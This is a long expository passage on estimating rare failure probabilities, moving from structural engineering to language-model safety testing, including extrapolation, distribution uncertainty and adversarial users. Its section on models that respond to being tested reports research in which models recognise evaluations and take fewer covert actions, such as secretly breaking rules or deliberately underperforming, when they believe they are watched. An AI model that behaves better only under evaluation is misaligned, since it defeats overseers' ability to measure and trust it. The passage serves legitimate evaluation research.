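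Dorman and colleagues report estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from about a million samples, which they call a 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling because direct sampling would need, on average, 10¹⁴ completions to produce one such text. They count about eight million generated texts for the readability estimates, which would make the gain closer to 10⁷. Both figures describe how far into the tail the method reaches, not how accurate it is. Direct sampling can't check estimates much below 10⁻⁶. When the researchers doubled the number of MCMC steps, a few tail estimates changed by nearly 100%, and they think those estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude.

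Many of the highest-scoring texts repeated a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times to form one very long word. The model gave these texts fairly high probabilities for such strange text. The method had correctly found texts with extreme scores, but they were broken rather than sophisticated. A tester who reported only the probability of an extreme score would have given a misleading picture of how the model fails.

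Strongly tilted chains also tended to get stuck in such texts. To change an early word, the program has to cut the text near the beginning, which discards nearly everything that made the score high, so it usually rejects the result. The problem would be worse with longer answers.

The most serious obstacle for safety testing is the need for a graded score. As with subset simulation, a yes-or-no verdict can't guide the chains toward failures, so Dorman and colleagues advise using a graded substitute, such as a count of suspicious words. Angell and colleagues' method works with a yes-or-no verdict because it uses the altered model, rather than a score, to steer samples toward failures.

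### What an outside evaluator would need

These methods differ greatly in the model access they require. A developer can use any of them on its own model, but an outside evaluator often has less access.

| Method | What is random | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | prompts, answers or both | the model's answers |
| Dorman and colleagues | answers | answers that continue from a chosen point |
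| Angell and colleagues | answers | token probabilities and the ability to alter the model internally |
| QLD | prompts | final activations and the weights that turn them into logits |
| ITGIS and MHIS | prompts | gradients, which normally require all the weights |
| Cumulant methods | inputs | all the weights |

GA-AMLS needs roughly the same access as QLD, and Weighted Ensemble needs the model's hidden states to form its best groups. Anyone can get all of this access for models with public weights, but an evaluator of a proprietary model may be able to use only the methods in the first two rows.

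Dorman and colleagues say that their method works through a standard public interface, which is true only if the interface lets the evaluator supply the start of an answer and have the model continue it. A service that accepts only users' messages doesn't allow this, and if the provider hides a model's reasoning, the evaluator can't cut the text in the middle of it. The evaluator also needs a great many answers. The story model's estimates took about 10⁹ generated tokens for one prompt. Dorman and colleagues compare this with the roughly 10¹⁵ tokens a month that Google reports processing, a rate at which 10⁹ tokens take a few seconds. A large developer could afford that for many prompts, but an outside evaluator paying for each token might not.

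A developer could give evaluators more access without handing over the weights. It could run the altered model itself and give the evaluator each sampled answer with its probability under both the altered and original models. The evaluator could then choose its own judge and calculate the estimate independently. The evaluator would still have to trust that the probabilities came from the same model that the public uses.

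## Extrapolating from frequent failures to rare ones

Importance sampling makes failures more common and corrects for this by weighting each sample. Extrapolation also makes failures more common, but the tester does this by a known amount at each of several settings, counts the failures at each one, fits a curve to the results and extends it to the real setting. This avoids weights, which can degenerate in high dimension, but the estimate depends on the curve still holding beyond the settings that were measured.

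### Inflating the spread of the inputs

Asymptotic sampling, which the engineer Christian Bucher introduced in 2009, multiplies the standard deviation of every input in standard normal space by 1/f, with f below 1. If the boundary is flat, a design point at distance d is then only fd standard deviations away. For the beam with d = 4, doubling the standard deviation (f = 0.5) lowers the reliability index to 2 and raises the failure probability to 2.3%. A thousand runs then contain about 23 failures, and doubling the index estimated from them gives the original 4.

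If the boundary is curved, the tester converts each measured probability p(f) into an index β(f) = −Φ⁻¹(p(f)) and fits

β(f) = Af + B/f.

This shape follows from Breitung's formula. Inflating the spread multiplies the distance to the design point, d, by f and divides each curvature by f, so their product stays the same. The formula's correction factor, C, depends only on these products, so it is the same for every f, and p(f) ≈ CΦ(−fd). Because Φ(−fd − t) is close to Φ(−fd)e^(−fdt), multiplying by C adds t = −ln C/(fd) to the index. So A is d, and B is −ln C/d. Dividing the equation by f gives β(f)/f = A + B/f², which is a straight line in 1/f².

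The earlier system that fails if u₁ ≥ 4 or u₁ ≤ −4 is a simple test case. It has two flat boundaries, so C = 2.

| Spread (1/f) | f | Failure probability | β(f) | β(f)/f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 11.0% | 1.23 | 3.07 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.6% | 1.69 | 3.38 |
| 1.67 | 0.6 | 1.6% | 2.13 | 3.56 |

The best line has A = 3.94 and B = −0.14. At f = 1 the index is 3.80, which gives a failure probability of 7.1 × 10⁻⁵, compared with the true value of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The table uses exact probabilities. If they were instead estimated from 1,000 runs at each spread, the final index would have a standard deviation of about 0.22, and a change of one standard deviation would change the probability by a factor of about 2.4. The extrapolated estimate would therefore be rough, but plain Monte Carlo with the same total of 3,000 runs would probably find no failures.

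In *Time-Variant Structural Reliability Analysis*, Bucher (2020) reports similar scatter on a flat boundary with a true index of 5. The average estimate was between 4.94 and 5.00 whether there were 10 inputs or 100,000. In *Solution of the first passage problem by asymptotic sampling*, Bucher (2009) tested a structure in a simulated earthquake with 1,000 inputs. The index was 3.70 from 1,000 sample points, compared with 3.75 from a million plain samples. With 100 points it was 3.35, which makes the failure probability more than four times too high.

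The method only counts failures, so it works even when each test gives just a yes-or-no result, which would make subset simulation stall. Chip designers use a closely related method, scaled-sigma sampling, for this reason. *Fast Statistical Analysis of Rare Failure Events for SRAM Circuits* proposes it for memory circuits whose performance measure takes only discrete values.

Inflating the spread doesn't always make failures more common, though. For the earlier boundary, which bends away from the origin with a curvature of 0.01 in each of 1,000 directions, doubling the spread raises the index from about 8.8 to about 11, because the samples move sideways to where the boundary is farther away. Islands of failure surrounded by safe cases cause a related problem, since a wider spread can carry samples past them. Bucher suspects islands in a test on a vibrating structure with 1,500 inputs, where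 asymptotic sampling estimated a failure probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ and plain Monte Carlo estimated 0.7 × 10⁻⁵.

### Asymptotic subset simulation

Rashki, Faes and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic subset simulation*, combine this idea with subset simulation. Their scale parameter λ plays the role of f. The program starts with a wide spread, typically λ = 0.5, and finds failures by plain Monte Carlo. It then raises λ slightly, uses the cases that still fail as seeds for Markov chains, and estimates the conditional probability as usual. After several such steps it stops, fits

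p(λ) ≈ q exp(−a(λ − b)ᶜ)

to the probabilities so far, and reads off the value at λ = 1.

This curve comes from extreme value theory, but the geometry of the design point leads to the same form. For a flat boundary at distance d, the probability Φ(−λd) is roughly e^(−λ²d²/2) times a slowly varying factor, so a = d²/2, b = 0 and c = 2. Curvature mainly changes q. Rashki and colleagues also fit six other curves and average the results, and they advise deleting any curve whose result is far from the rest. The estimate therefore depends partly on the engineer's judgement, and the deleted curve could be the right one.

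The levels depend only on whether a case fails at a given spread, so a misleading g can't move the samples away from the main failure region. The table shows two of the paper's tests, one with two inputs and a deliberately awkward g, and the other on a vibrating structure with 1,501 inputs.

| Method | Two inputs: estimate | Runs | 1,501 inputs: estimate | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000,000 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 20,000,000 |
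| Standard subset simulation | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 5,500 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 8,693 |
| Scaled levels up to λ = 1, no extrapolation | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7,321 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 5,456 |
| Extrapolation | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2,367 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,523 |
| Extrapolation from fewer levels | not reported | not reported | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,319 |

The first test is a clear success. The second is less reassuring than Rashki and colleagues suggest, because the estimate falls as the extrapolation gets longer, and the shortest run's estimate is about six times too low. The scaled levels also have to be nested: a case that fails must still fail when all its inputs are scaled away from the origin by the same factor. Failure regions shaped like islands break this condition. For a ten-storey frame with such regions, Rashki and colleagues went back to extrapolating from ordinary thresholds on g.

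### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A prompt has no spread to increase, but a larger sample of prompts usually contains worse ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the worst prompts in a small sample to the worst in a large one. They define a prompt's "elicitation probability", written q(x) earlier, as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. Even if no answer in a test is harmful, some prompts are more likely than others to produce a harmful one.

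Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random draws. Its central theorem is that if the maximum of n independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a fixed distribution as n grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. In one of these, the Gumbel family, the probability of exceeding a high value x falls roughly as e^(−x/s), where s is a constant.

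Jones and colleagues therefore give each query the score ψ = −ln(−ln q) and assume that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ is linear in ψ. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a share of 1/n. Under this assumption, −ln q shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. For example, if one query in 100 has q of at least 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has q of at least 10⁻⁶, the size of the exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. The forecast is then 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁵, for one query in 10,000 and about 4 × 10⁻⁴ for one in 100,000.

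The theorem doesn't establish that these scores belong to the Gumbel family, or that 1,000 queries reach far enough into the tail. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel family by analogy with training, where a language model's loss falls as a power law, because picking the worst of n queries is also a kind of optimisation. This analogy is weaker support than asymptotic sampling has. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, add that the line may not be straight even if the scores belong to the Gumbel family. For example, the maximum of normal draws converges to a Gumbel distribution, but the logarithm of a normal tail is curved.

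Most tests used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000, and no forecast covered more than three orders of magnitude. For misuse, the researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances and mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. They also tested whether 100,000 different system prompts, which set up a model for a particular job, led it to choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. The baseline in the table assumes that all the scores, not only the highest, follow a normal distribution.

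| Forecast | Average error, in orders of magnitude | Same for the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability among n queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Multiple choice: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Multiple choice: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.1 |

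An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts in the top row were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. In a smaller test closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, over at most 10,000 queries.

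In every test, the small and large samples came from the same distribution, and nobody adapted the queries to the model. Angell and colleagues also used extreme value theory to forecast the worst of their reworded requests, but they used 30% of the set to forecast the other 70%, which is a very short extrapolation.

### Interpolating between two models

Jones and colleagues extrapolate across prompts. In a 2026 forum post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri keep the prompt fixed, so only the answer is random, and extrapolate across models. They tested Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, together with a version of it altered to seldom refuse. At each token, they mix the two models' logits, with weight α on the original and 1 − α on the altered model, so α = 1 gives the original model. Goodfire, where Aranguri works, had earlier exaggerated the difference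 between two models' logits to make harmful responses 10 to 300 times more common, but its aim was to find such responses rather than predict how often they occur.

The program first lowers α from 0.95 in steps of 0.05, with ten answers at each step, until at least half the answers comply with the harmful request. It then raises α back towards 1, with 13 to 100 answers per step, and stops when none comply. Finally, it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extends the line to α = 1.

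Pernice and Aranguri present the straight line as an empirical finding. A simple case suggests why it might hold. Suppose one token decides whether the model complies. Mixing the logits then makes the log-odds of compliance, ln(p/(1 − p)), exactly linear in α, and for small p the log-odds nearly equal ln p. If the altered model complies 99% of the time and the original once in 100,000, the mixture complies 44% of the time at α = 0.3 and 0.6% at α = 0.6. A line through ln p at 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ at α = 1, about twice the true value. A line through the log-odds would be exact in this one-token case, but full answers involve many tokens.

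Pernice and Aranguri started with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and kept those that the original model never complied with in 100 answers. They then split these requests by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 answers. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random request the model complied with above a random one it never complied with. Extrapolation matched plain sampling on this measure with up to 30 times fewer answers.

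This shows that the method can separate riskier requests from safer ones. The score doesn't measure whether the probabilities are accurate, because it would be the same if every estimate were 1,000 times too high. The method also beat a version of importance sampling that lacked the early switch to the original model, which Angell and colleagues use to limit the weights. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that a tester needs a second model that fails often, and that the straight-line relationship may not hold in other settings.

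### When the rare failures have a different cause

All of these methods assume that whatever causes failures in the measured range also causes them at the real setting. Schwarzer and Niekum tested Jones and colleagues' forecast on user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

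They split the forecast's error into three parts. One is noise, which usually makes the forecast too high when the line uses only ten scores. This may help to explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Another is curvature of the tail, which can push the forecast either way. The last arises when the small sample happens to lack a rare, risky kind of prompt, and it always pushes the forecast down. If a share ε of prompts is of the rare kind, the chance that m test prompts contain none while n deployed prompts contain at least one is

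(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ].

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model fail half the time. There is a 90% chance that none of 1,000 test prompts contains the phrase. If the test prompts follow the pattern in the earlier example, the forecast failure probability for the worst of 100,000 deployed prompts is about 4 × 10⁻⁴. But about ten of those deployed prompts contain the phrase, and about five of them produce a failure.

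Schwarzer and Niekum make the forecast more accurate by fine-tuning the model so that its riskiest prompts fall on the line the forecast assumes. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold on passwords not used in training. A gentler version cut it 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts. But the training data has to include the rare kinds of prompt, and they tested only kinds the model had trained on.

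A tester can't detect the phrase's effect from the 1,000 test scores in the example, because the scores would look the same if it had no effect. They would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the phrase at least once, or a separate set of prompts that someone suspects are risky. If scored prompts from deployment are available, Schwarzer and Niekum suggest comparing the distribution of their scores with that of the test scores, over the range that both cover. Once an error has appeared, refitting the line with more of the top scores helps to identify its cause, because this should reduce an error caused by noise but can increase one caused by the shape of the tail.

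Interpolation between models can fail in the same way. Suppose the probability of compliance through weakened refusals is 10% at α = 0.4 and falls tenfold with every further 0.1, reaching 10⁻⁷ in the original model at α = 1. Suppose also that both models misread the request and answer harmfully once in 100,000 times, at every α. Extrapolating from the lower values of α then gives 10⁻⁷, but the true probability is 100 times higher. The failure rate stops falling at about α = 0.8, but a tester would need roughly 300,000 answers at α = 0.9 to be fairly sure of seeing one failure. Finding the failure by plain sampling from the original model would take as many. Reading the failures at each value of α takes fewer answers and may show the cause starting to change before the rate does.

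## When the distribution of inputs is not known

Every method described so far assumes that the tester knows the input distribution f(x). The failure probability is an integral of f(x) over the inputs that cause failure, so an error in f causes an error in the estimate. Drawing more samples from the wrong f makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error. Estimates for rare failures are affected most because they depend on the tail of f, where there are hardly any data.

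### Three distributions with the same mean and spread

Suppose the largest load on a structure in a year has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, and the structure fails if the load exceeds its strength of 2. The load might be normal, lognormal (its logarithm is normal) or Gumbel, the extreme-value distribution from the previous section.

| Assumed distribution | Chance of a load above 1.2 | Above 1.5 | Above 2 (failure) | Strength needed for p = 10⁻⁶ |
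|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 15.9% | 0.6% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.95 |
| Lognormal | 15.4% | 1.6% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.51 |
| Gumbel | 14.4% | 2.2% | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.06 |

The three distributions give similar probabilities for ordinary loads, but their failure probabilities differ by a factor of up to 3,200. Fifty years of measurements would rarely show which one is right. The chance that such a record contains no load above 1.5 is 73% for the normal distribution, 45% for the lognormal and 32% for the Gumbel, so the absence of such a load does little to distinguish them.

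Grigoriu, Veneziano and Cornell (1979), in *Probabilistic Modelling as Decision Making*, named the arbitrary choice of distribution as one of the obstacles to using reliability theory in structural design, and said this problem was worst where designers demand high reliability and have little information.

### Agreed probability models

Engineers deal with the problem mainly by agreeing on the distributions in advance. Ditlevsen and Madsen (2005), in *Structural Reliability Methods*, compare this to testing the strength of materials. Results from different test procedures aren't comparable, so the profession standardised the procedures. Ditlevsen and Madsen argue that a design code should likewise specify every part of the probability model that two engineers could choose differently without contradicting the data.

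The JCSS Probabilistic Model Code recommends distributions for loads and material properties. Its *Reliability* chapter tells engineers to calculate failure probabilities with the standard distribution types, and to test any other type against representative observations. *Annex D* explains that the type needs to be set in advance because the results can be very sensitive to it, and learning it from data would take an unrealistic number of observations.

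The target reliability then comes from existing practice. Ditlevsen and Madsen reason that society accepts the structures it already has, so a code committee can calculate their reliability with the agreed model and adopt the result as the target. Suppose the existing structures in the example all have a strength of 2. A committee that assumes normal loads would set a target failure probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and one that assumes Gumbel loads would set 9.2 × 10⁻⁴. Both committees would approve the same structures, although at most one of the figures can be the true failure probability.

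This works only for designs that resemble the existing ones. If both committees decide that a hospital should be 100 times less likely to fail, the first will require a strength of 2.16 and the second will require 2.72.

*Annex D* interprets the calculated probabilities as degrees of belief, which should be right on average over many decisions. Like EN 1990, it does not treat them as observable failure rates, because the data are too scarce. It also rejects treating them as a pure formality, because engineers could then not update them with new data or use them to weigh costs. *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* (Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes probabilistic methods as mainly book-keeping that keeps probabilities consistent with the models and observations behind them.

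One odd consequence, which Ditlevsen and Madsen point out, is that tests showing a part to be weaker than expected can raise its calculated reliability, if they also reduce the uncertainty about its strength enough. The beam from the first section had a strength with mean 200 and standard deviation 20, which gave β = 4. If tests of the steel show that the mean is only 190 but the standard deviation is 10, β rises to 4.99 and the failure probability falls about 100-fold.

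### Chance and ignorance

Engineers call uncertainty "aleatory" if it comes from chance and "epistemic" if it comes from ignorance. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) draws the line pragmatically, calling uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. For example, uncertainty about a concrete beam's strength is largely aleatory before the beam is cast, but epistemic afterwards, because the strength is then fixed and an engineer could measure it.

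The distinction matters because the same uncertainty about the distribution can apply to many structures. Suppose an engineer thinks the normal and Gumbel distributions are equally likely to be right for 10,000 structures like the one in the table. The average annual failure probability is 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, so the engineer would expect about five failures a year. But if the Gumbel distribution is right, there will be about nine a year, and if the normal is right, there will be about one every 350 years. Averaging over many structures reduces the effect of chance but not the error from using the wrong distribution, and the same is true of averaging over a billion queries to a language model.

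### Bounds over a set of distributions

An engineer who doesn't want to pick one distribution can calculate the lowest and highest failure probability over a set of distributions. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give an example with a normal strength (mean 50, standard deviation 10) and a normal load (mean 20, standard deviation 4), for which the failure probability is 2.7 × 10⁻³. They then let both means and the standard deviation of the strength vary by 10%, and the standard deviation of the load by 25%. The failure probability then ranges from 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.8 × 10⁻², a factor of about 500, which they consider too wide to be useful. They recommend identifying the parameters that matter most and collecting data on those.

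They also tried allowing distributions of any shape that stayed between the highest and lowest of their normal curves. This widened the interval only slightly, to between 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.0 × 10⁻². Because the outer limits are themselves normal curves, they exclude much heavier tails, so the small change does not show that shape hardly matters.

These bounds are easy to calculate when p has a formula, but when g requires a long computer simulation, repeating subset simulation for every candidate distribution would take a lot of computation. *Imprecise subset simulation for reliability analysis* (Giovanis and Shields, 2021) uses the available data to infer a set of plausible input distributions, runs subset simulation once with a distribution that covers the whole set, and reweights the samples for each candidate. This gives a range of failure probabilities. The range covers only the families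 of distribution the engineer considered, and a heavy-tailed candidate can still produce a few very large weights if the sampling distribution covers its tail poorly.

A newer method with a similar name addresses a different problem. In *Imprecise probabilistic subset simulation for rigorous bounding of the failure probability*, Nikolov and Hristov (2026) take the input distribution as known and study uncertainty in g, which arises when a simulation stops before its answer is exact. An earlier method combined these uncertainties as if they were independent, but Nikolov and Hristov use bounds that hold for any dependence. For example, if two events each have a probability of 10%, the probability of both is 1% if they are independent, but anywhere from 0 to 10% if their relationship is unknown.

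Nikolov and Hristov tested the method on a simple function with a failure probability of about 0.0066. In 100 repeated runs at one setting, the method's 95% intervals contained the value from ordinary subset simulation 51 times, compared with fewer than 10 for the earlier method. That is a big improvement, but a 95% interval that misses about half the time isn't yet a rigorous bound. They suspect that the cause is the sampling procedure they took from the earlier method.

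### How small a change is enough

How much does the input distribution have to change before a rare failure becomes common? The Kullback–Leibler divergence D, introduced with importance sampling, is one way to measure the change. It is also called relative entropy, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Let P be the distribution that the tester assumed and Q the real one, and let failures have probability p under P and q under Q. D is the average of ln(Q/P) over cases drawn from Q, and it splits into two parts:

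D = [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))] + [differences within the failing cases and within the safe cases].

The second part can't be negative. It is zero if Q multiplies the probability of every failing case by q/p and the probability of every safe case by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The first part, computed with "fail" and "safe" as the only two outcomes, is therefore the size of the smallest change that can raise the failure probability from p to q.

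For p = 10⁻⁶ and q = 1%, it is

0.01 × ln(10,000) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

This change is small by ordinary standards, equal in D to moving a normal distribution by 0.4 standard deviations, but it makes failures 10,000 times as common. If p starts at 10⁻⁹ instead, the change needed to reach 1% is still only 0.15 nats.

The 10,000-fold increase is the worst case, and it requires a change that raises the probability of the failures specifically. If the failures are the upper tail of a normal distribution, moving that distribution 0.4 standard deviations towards them makes them only about seven times as common. Knowing what kind of change to expect therefore allows a much tighter bound than knowing only that D is small.

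Measuring the input distribution more accurately also saves little effort. To guarantee that a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ stays below 10⁻⁵, the tester would need to know that D is below 0.000014 nats. Collecting 20-to-1 evidence for or against a difference that small takes roughly 200,000 observations. By the rule of three, showing directly that p is below 10⁻⁵ takes 300,000 failure-free trials, so the tester might as well run the trials.

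### Images and prompts

Testers add independent normal noise to images because it is mathematically convenient, but fog, glare and a dirty lens change neighbouring pixels together. Testers also often simply choose the size of the noise. In the earlier example with the nearest failure at a distance of 0.5, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.12 increases FORM's estimate from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

The distribution of prompts is even harder to establish. Prompts have no equivalent of the JCSS code, and no long history of accepted designs from which a committee could derive a target. Angell and colleagues found that even the wording of a single request can change its failure probability by orders of magnitude. The distribution also changes after release, often in the direction that does the most damage. If one kind of request makes up 0.1% of use and fails 1% of the time, while everything else never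 fails, the overall failure probability is 10⁻⁵. If a popular product built around that kind of request then raises its share to 5%, the failure probability becomes 5 × 10⁻⁴ without any change to the model. Wind loads don't usually concentrate on one weakness like this, but requests from new products often do, and an attacker would concentrate them there on purpose.

### Operational profiles for language models

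Software engineers call the distribution of tasks that users actually bring to a program its operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, make this profile an explicit part of the estimate. Their method, HIP-LLM, divides tasks into domains such as coding, and each domain into subdomains such as basic Python. If θᵢⱼ is the success rate in subdomain j of domain i, the overall success rate is

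Σᵢ Wᵢ Σⱼ Ωᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ,

where Wᵢ is the domain's share of all use and Ωᵢⱼ is the subdomain's share of the domain. Subdomains in the same domain share information, so strong results in one kind of coding raise the estimate for another. Domains are independent of each other.

HIP-LLM is Bayesian, meaning that it starts with a prior belief about the success rates and updates it with test results. Instead of one prior it uses a whole range, and reports the range of answers. Suppose a coin lands heads 3 times in 10 tosses. A prior worth two earlier heads and two earlier tails gives an estimated chance of heads of 5/14, or 0.36. If each of those two numbers can be anything from 1 to 3, the estimate can be anything from 0.29 to 0.43. (The paper gives 0.31 to 0.38 for this example, which appears to be a slip.)

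The researchers tested four models on two sets of coding problems and two sets of reading questions. They had no usage data, so they weighted each dataset by its size, which made coding 15% of use and reading 85%. They say these weights are a stand-in and unsuitable for a real deployment. Under these weights, the scores in their table imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 fails on about 19% of tasks. Swapping the two shares, which might better match a programmer's use, raises the failure rate to about 46%. The comparison between models is less trustworthy, because Claude Haiku 3.5 has the best score on one reading dataset in the table but is ranked last on it in the discussion.

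Failures in these tests are far from rare. When failures are rare, the estimate can depend almost entirely on the choice of prior. Suppose a model has completed 10,000 tasks without a failure, and a tester wants the chance that it also completes the next million. The simplest calculation, which assumes a single success rate, gives 1% with a uniform prior and 63% with a more optimistic prior whose average success rate is 91%. Reporting the whole range is honest, but the range is too wide to be much help to someone deciding whether to release the model.

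HIP-LLM also assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, so it does not cover agents that carry information from one task to the next. It suggests building the profile from logs of real use and updating it regularly. This should give good estimates of the shares of common tasks, but a log of 100,000 tasks will usually contain no example of a kind that occurs once in a million.

### Choosing the distribution instead

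In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (ICML 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues define the input distribution themselves. "Five nines" means 99.999% success, or a failure probability of 10⁻⁵. They turned school maths problems into nine templates with slots for names, objects and numbers. Each template has about 100,000 versions, all equally likely. The model answers each version several times and its most common answer counts as its final answer, so both the prompt and the answers are random.

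The failures were highly concentrated. In a problem about juggling, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, involved the fraction 2/7. In a recipe problem, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B occurred when the ratio of sugar to water ended in 1, often because the model introduced an unnecessary conversion between cups and teaspoons.

The cross-entropy method can exploit this pattern. Each round makes the slot values that led to wrong answers more common, and after ten rounds the method mixes in the original distribution to limit the weights. In the best case, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, it needed 156 times fewer prompts than plain Monte Carlo for the same precision. Most reductions were much smaller, and the method barely reduced the number of prompts for the same model on a template where failures were more common and more spread out. On another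 template, the estimated failure probabilities of the three models were 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061%, differences that an ordinary test of a few hundred questions would miss.

The reported savings are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of several settings, and identifying that setting required a reference value that a tester wouldn't have. A failure probability of 0.025% is also 25 times the 0.001% that five-nines reliability allows. The method can't learn anything until it finds a failure, and at p = 10⁻⁵, ten rounds of 10,000 prompts have a 37% chance of finding none.

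When failures are concentrated in a small share of inputs, these estimates need little compute, but they are also sensitive to the input distribution. Suppose the fraction 2/7 appears in one version in 20 and accounts for 82% of the failures. On a worksheet that uses 2/7 in every question, the failure probability would be about 16 times as high. Using a uniform distribution makes models comparable, much as the JCSS code does for structures, but it gives little information about how often they will fail for real users.

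### Models that respond to being tested

A language model may behave differently in a test than in use, because signs of a test are part of its input. A bridge, by comparison, bends by the same amount under a test load as under traffic of the same weight. The closest engineering precedent is probably the software that Volkswagen deliberately put in its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests, although a language model can acquire similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

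Models can often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

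Recognising a test distorts an estimate only if it also changes what the model does. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research looked for this effect in their 2025 paper *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Extra training cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were being evaluated, and experiments showed that increasing this awareness reduced covert actions while decreasing it made them more frequent. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

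Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model remarked that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with such suspicions, misaligned behaviour became more common in some of the tests.

The effect on a failure estimate is easy to calculate. Let a be the failure probability when the model treats a case as a test and b the failure probability when it doesn't, with both the prompt and the answer random. If the model treats a share t of the test cases as tests, the tester measures

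ta + (1 − t)b.

Suppose a model fails with probability a = 10⁻⁶ when it believes it is being tested and b = 10⁻³ when it believes it is in real use, and that it recognizes t = 99% of tests. The tester measures a failure probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, the true failure probability is 10⁻³, about 90 times higher. More samples would narrow the error bar around the wrong value. Tests can also overestimate the failure probability, since a model that takes a scenario for fiction may do things in it that it would not do for a real user.

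In principle, this is one more difference between the assumed and real input distributions, so importance weights could correct it. But the tester would have to know which features of a prompt the model reacts to and how common they are in real use. If every test case contains some giveaway, the test distribution gives zero probability to inputs without one, and no weighting can correct for that. Methods that search for rare failures may make the problem worse, because strings of random tokens and heavily altered prompts look less like real use than ordinary tests do. Replaying real users' requests removes many of the giveaways, though an agent may still detect that the files are fake or that its emails reach no one.

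## When users search for failures

An engineer may be unsure how strong the wind will be, but the distribution of wind speeds doesn't depend on what the engineer builds. Some users of a machine learning system, however, study the system and then choose the inputs most likely to make it fail. Because they don't draw their inputs from f(x), they may easily reach a failure region that has negligible probability under f(x).

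Suppose a language model gives a harmful answer whenever a prompt contains one particular string of 12 letters. If every ordinary prompt contained one random 12-letter string, the probability of failure would be 1/26¹² per prompt, or about 10⁻¹⁷. A service with a billion queries a day would fail by accident about once in 260,000 years, but anyone who knew the string could make it fail every time. Image classifiers have the same weakness, because an attacker who finds the smallest adversarial perturbation can apply it instead of waiting for random noise to produce it.

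Webb and colleagues acknowledge that when there is an "explicit and effective adversary", the distance to the closest failure may matter more than how common failures are, which is what their splitting method estimates. The failures may also have a total probability of exactly zero, or one below P_min, where their program reports zero. Under continuous random noise, for example, any single picture has probability zero, but an attacker can still submit it.

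### A population with a few attackers

Let η be the share of queries that come from attackers, p_att the share of those queries that succeed, and p_ord the failure probability of everyone else's queries. With both prompts and answers random, the overall failure probability is

p = (1 − η) p_ord + η p_att.

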